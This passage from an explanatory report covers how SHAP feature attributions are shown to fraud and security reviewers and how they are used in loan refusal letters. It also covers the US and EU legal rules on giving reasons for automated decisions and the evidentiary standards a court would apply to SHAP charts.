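Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score has the most evidence, but the results are mixed. In the apartment-price experiments, making an estimate first seemed to help people who could see the model's formula correct its mistakes. In the skin-disease study, the order affected deference more than accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software helped doctors most before they had formed a hypothesis and hardly at all afterwards. Asking for a judgement first suits work in which following a wrong score seriously harms someone, such as by locking out an innocent employee. It suits emergencies less well, and a tired reviewer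 may type anything to get to the score.

The error rate should be calculated from past flags that investigators have resolved. The model's confidence figure is a poor substitute because it influences people even when it is badly calibrated. Reviewers may ignore the reference and the variation, as people often ignore small print.

The rule about verbs allows "The night login raised the score" but not "The session is dangerous because of the night login". Careful wording keeps false claims out of the file, but the experiment with neutral explanations suggests it won't stop people from relying too much on the model.

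### A bad display and a better one

Here is a bad display of the flagged session:

> **THREAT DETECTED: 80% RISK**
>
> This session is high-risk because the employee logged in at an unusual hour and downloaded a large volume of data. The use of an unfamiliar device further confirms the threat.
>
> Top drivers: bulk download (0.35), night login (0.30), new device (0.10)

The headline presents a score as a probability. "Unusual hour" is wrong if the employee works nights, and "large volume" is too vague to check. "Further confirms" is unwarranted because the business trip could explain both the device and the hour. The display doesn't name the reference or link to any record.

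A better display has two screens. The first contains no score:

> **Session for review**
>
> - Login at 02:14 (open login record; open staff rota)
> - 5 GB copied from the file server (open file list)
> - First login from this laptop (open equipment register)
>
> What do you think happened, and what would you do next?

The second opens once the analyst has answered. The error rate comes from the base-rate example, and the ranges are invented:

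> **The model score is 0.80**, and the system flags scores of 0.50 or more. The score is not the probability of theft. About 8 of every 100 flagged sessions have turned out to be malicious. The table below describes the model's score and is not further evidence about the employee. The retrained models differed on whether the night login or the bulk download contributed more.
>
> | Feature | Contribution compared with a quiet account (score 0.05) | Range of that contribution over 25 retrained models | Contribution compared with a night-shift account (score 0.15) | Score without this feature |
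> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Night login | 0.30 | 0.26–0.34 | 0 | 0.30 |
> | Bulk download | 0.35 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
> | New device | 0.10 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

An analyst can check the laptop in the equipment register on the first screen, before any bar has made the new device look sinister.

The second screen is a lot to read in two minutes. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals. They suggest a quick overview with optional detail, which is how the combined style in the security study worked. The team could keep the score and the error rate visible and show the table only on request.

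Nobody has tested this display, so the team should compare it with the score alone and with a sham chart in a trial like the one described earlier. The team should also log how often analysts open the original records. If analysts open them less often when the table is available, the table is replacing the checks it was meant to prompt.

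## Giving reasons to the person affected and to a court

Once an analyst locks an employee's account or a lender refuses a loan, people outside the team can ask why, and the organisation may have to tell them. It may also have to give the person affected enough information to contest the decision, for example by showing that a record is wrong. If the dispute reaches a court, the organisation may have to prove a fact, such as that the employee took the files.

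A feature attribution can help explain a decision, because it describes what moved the model's score. It is less useful to someone who wants to contest the decision, since it doesn't show whether the underlying record is correct or what would have changed the outcome. If an employee is accused of taking files, an attribution can't prove that they did, because it adds no evidence about the employee.

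An attribution explains only the score, not the analyst's decision. If the analyst locked the account because the laptop was missing from the equipment register, the missing entry is the reason, and a SHAP chart would be the wrong answer to an employee who asks why.

### Specific reasons for a refused loan

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons, either at once or on request. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

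In its official commentary on these rules, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that lenders need not give a fixed number of reasons, but that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

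The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If an application passes the scoring stage but an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score falls in a grey band and an employee refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. A lender that copies the top SHAP features into every letter will therefore give the wrong reasons whenever its reviewers refuse people on other grounds.

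### From bars to reason codes

Lenders wrote such letters long before SHAP existed, using scorecards that give each applicant points for each factor. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here are both methods for an invented applicant, with a pass mark of 100:

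| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 10 | 22 | 12 | 26 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 19 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 23 | 3 | 34 | 14 |
| Savings | 15 | 16 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Income | 25 | 22 | −3 | 26 | 1 |
| Total | 82 | 102 | 20 | 125 | 43 |

Apart from the sign, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values of an additive model, computed against two different references. The choice of reference matters here too. The commentary permits both methods, but a lender that gives two reasons would name debt and length of history under one, and debt and missed payments under the other.

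A complex model has no fixed number of points for each factor, so lenders can use attributions instead to choose the reasons for a refusal. The software computes the applicant's attributions against a reference, such as accepted applicants, and keeps only the inputs that pushed towards refusal. It adds up the attributions of inputs that measure the same thing and looks up each group in a table of reason codes, each of which stands for a standard sentence. The letter then lists the few reasons with the largest totals.

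Any of these steps can introduce mistakes. Suppose the data record missed payments in three columns, each with an attribution of 0.02, while a short credit history has 0.03. Unless the lender adds the three together, the letter will list the short history first, although missed payments contributed twice as much. The lookup table can also replace a precise input with a vaguer reason or a different one.

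Under the commentary, a lender may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two methods described. Shapley values clearly qualify for an additive model, where the results are the same. For a model with strong interactions, nobody can check the similarity by calculation, because the model gives no separate score for each factor. A lender using such a model should at least keep the results of deletion tests and what-if queries to show that the reasons it gave affected the score.

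### What became of the CFPB's circulars

The bureau addressed complex models in two circulars. In one, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they say their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with models that are harder to interpret.

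In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they could not tick the nearest reason on its sample-form checklist, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", if it didn't reflect the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) criticises the bureau's past guidance in general but does not specifically object to either circular. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and states that, in the meantime, the bureau will not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

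The bureau is now less likely to act against a lender over a vague letter, but the lender's legal duty is the same. The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and withdrawing them amended neither. The instructions for the CFPB's sample forms, which are part of the regulation, already contain the main point of the 2023 circular, that a lender can't comply by checking the closest reason on the list if it isn't the factor actually used. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

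According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and made three principal changes. The first removed the provisions supporting liability for neutral policies that hurt a protected group more than others. The second concerns statements that discourage applicants, and the third concerns special credit programmes run for profit. None of the three concerns the reasons a lender must give.

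### The European right to an explanation

European law puts more weight on contesting the decision. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

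A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal impossible to understand. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

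The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The court did not accept the company's vague answer, but it did not adopt the expert's list either. A company must explain its system even when the system is complex, as the American bureau had also told lenders in 2022.

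The Vienna court had asked whether companies must disclose the influence of each input on the score, which comes close to an attribution. The CJEU answered in more general terms, without mentioning SHAP or requiring a list of attributions. It suggested that a national court could be satisfied if the company told the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That calls for a what-if query, which a SHAP chart can't replace because the lengths of its bars need not match how much the score would change with different data.

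A list of attributions could still be part of an acceptable answer if it is faithful to the model and the company puts it into plain language. A line such as "debt ratio: +0.04" would probably fail on its own, because a customer could not learn from it how the company used the data or what would have changed the result.

Companies also can't refuse access simply by invoking trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access in such cases.

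This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender whose staff accept nearly every score would therefore be unwise to assume that their involvement exempts it.

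Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions made by people. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The systems covered include those used for credit scoring, hiring and welfare, though the credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

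An attribution doesn't fully explain the AI system's role in the decision or the decision's main elements, both of which Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to explain. It doesn't show whether a caseworker followed the score, overruled it or used it only to choose which files to open, and it leaves out anything the caseworker learned elsewhere. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal will usually fall under the GDPR instead.

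It is open to dispute whether people can already use Article 86. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so the postponement might also affect it.

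### Two letters to one applicant

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a complex model and refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. The model gives the same applicant a risk of 16%. Applicants whom the lender narrowly accepted have an average predicted risk of 9%, so the attribution divides a difference of 7 percentage points among the applicant's features. Debt payments contribute +4, the length of the credit history +2, a missed payment +1, savings +1 and income −1.

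One letter could read:

> We used AI to classify you as a high-risk borrower. Excessive debt caused 57% of your risk, and your poor credit habits and lack of savings added to it. You will qualify if you reduce your debt.

A defensible letter would be:

> We have declined your application. The principal reasons are your monthly debt payments in relation to your income ($1,800 out of $4,000) and the length of your credit history (14 months). We used a statistical model to estimate the risk that you would not repay the loan, and these two factors did the most to raise your estimate above those of applicants we narrowly accepted. If your debt payments had been $1,000 a month and everything else had stayed the same, your estimate would have been within our limit. We would assess any new application on the information available at that time. The debt figure and the length of your history come from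 your credit report. If either is wrong, you can send us the correct information and a member of staff will review the decision.

The first letter presents a score as a description of the person. If the model is well calibrated, a risk of 16% means that 84 of every 100 such applicants would repay. The second letter describes what the lender did and what its model estimated.

The 57% comes from dividing the 4 points for debt by the 7-point gap between the applicant and the reference group. It isn't debt's share of the applicant's risk, since 4 points are only a quarter of the 16% total. The word "caused" is also wrong, because the attribution describes a calculation. The second letter names the comparison group instead of giving percentages, so the applicant can see what "raised" means.

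The phrase "poor credit habits" refers to a single missed payment that added one point. An applicant can't check or correct a phrase like that, but they can compare the $1,800 figure with their bank statements and may notice that it includes a car loan they have already paid off. The first letter also omits the short credit history, which contributed more than the missed payment or the savings. The second letter gives only two reasons because the next two added just one point each. A cautious lender could list all four, as the commentary allows.

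A feature attribution chart cannot show that a loan applicant will qualify if they reduce their debt. The lender can only tell the applicant that a specific amount, such as $1,000, would be enough to qualify after running the model with that amount and recomputing every input that depends on it. The lender should also check that the top reasons stay the same across reruns and retraining before calling them the principal reasons.

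A shorter letter than the second would satisfy American law, which requires neither the dollar amounts nor the what-if result. It does require a notice of the applicant's rights, which the lender would add below. The what-if sentence would be the most valuable part for a European applicant, though the lender would also have to explain which other data it used.

### What a judge would ask of a SHAP plot

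A lender's letter of reasons explains its decision to the applicant, while evidence in court must help prove a disputed fact. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have asked whether anyone has tested a technique, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether experts have reviewed and accepted it. They also ask whether it fits the question in dispute.

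Fit is the hardest test for an attribution to pass. If an employer dismisses the employee from the flagged session and the dispute is about whether the employee stole files, the file server's logs are directly relevant, while an attribution chart only explains the model's score. The chart fits better when the dispute is about the model, such as when a refused applicant alleges that a lender's model relied on age. Even then, access to the model is better evidence, because an expert can change the applicant's age and record the new score.

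A judge should ask for tests of the employer's specific claim on the model it used, even if the employer can show that researchers have tested SHAP and published a great deal about it. A deletion test can support the claim that the download mattered to this detector's score, but not the claim that employees who download files at night are usually thieves.

Several numbers could be called the error rate. In the base-rate example, the detector flags only 1% of innocent sessions, and the employer could truthfully cite that figure. Yet about 92% of the sessions it flags are innocent, which is the number that matters to an employee whose session it flagged. Neither figure measures how often the chart is wrong. To measure that, an expert must first decide what counts as a correct chart, such as one that shows which way the score moves when an input changes, and then count the mistakes over many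 cases.

Standards are another weak point, because a chart that uses a quiet account as its reference and one that uses a night-shift account both follow the Shapley formula correctly but give the night login different attributions. An opposing lawyer could raise doubts about the first chart just by showing the second. An employer that fixed its reference before the dispute could answer that it did not choose the chart to win the case, but it would still have to defend the comparison.

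### The stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on a SHAP plot, but less clearly when an analyst without that expertise prints the chart and describes it to the jury. In 2025 the committee responsible for the evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony.

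Lawyers and judges disagreed over the proposal. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes complaints that the term "machine-generated" was too broad and that the problem had not yet arisen. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A witness statement in the hearing papers published by U.S. Courts (2026) reports a search that found no case in which a party had offered generative AI output without an expert. Fraud scores and SHAP charts don't come from generative AI, so the search is weak evidence about whether parties have offered those without an expert.

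In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule for further study instead of recommending it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The notes to the draft have no legal force, but they are useful to anyone preparing such evidence. Under them, the court would consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether the developer validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its output, the court should usually find the output unreliable. The party offering it could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate in validation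 studies. The notes do not mention attributions as a remedy. A SHAP plot would address only part of the objection, because it divides one score among the input features without showing how often such scores are right.

Progress has since slowed further. The law firm Proskauer reports that the parent committee also declined to act in June 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away.

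The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes instead to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Witnesses generally can't testify to what another person told them, and under this proposal they would need a recognised exception to testify to what an AI system told them. Furman's committee considered the existing hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

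Until one of these proposals succeeds, there may be no clear rule against an analyst telling a jury that "the system gave this session 0.80, mostly because of the download." The employee's lawyer can still object that the chart is irrelevant or misleading, and can ask the analyst what the bars were compared with and how many flagged employees turned out to be innocent.
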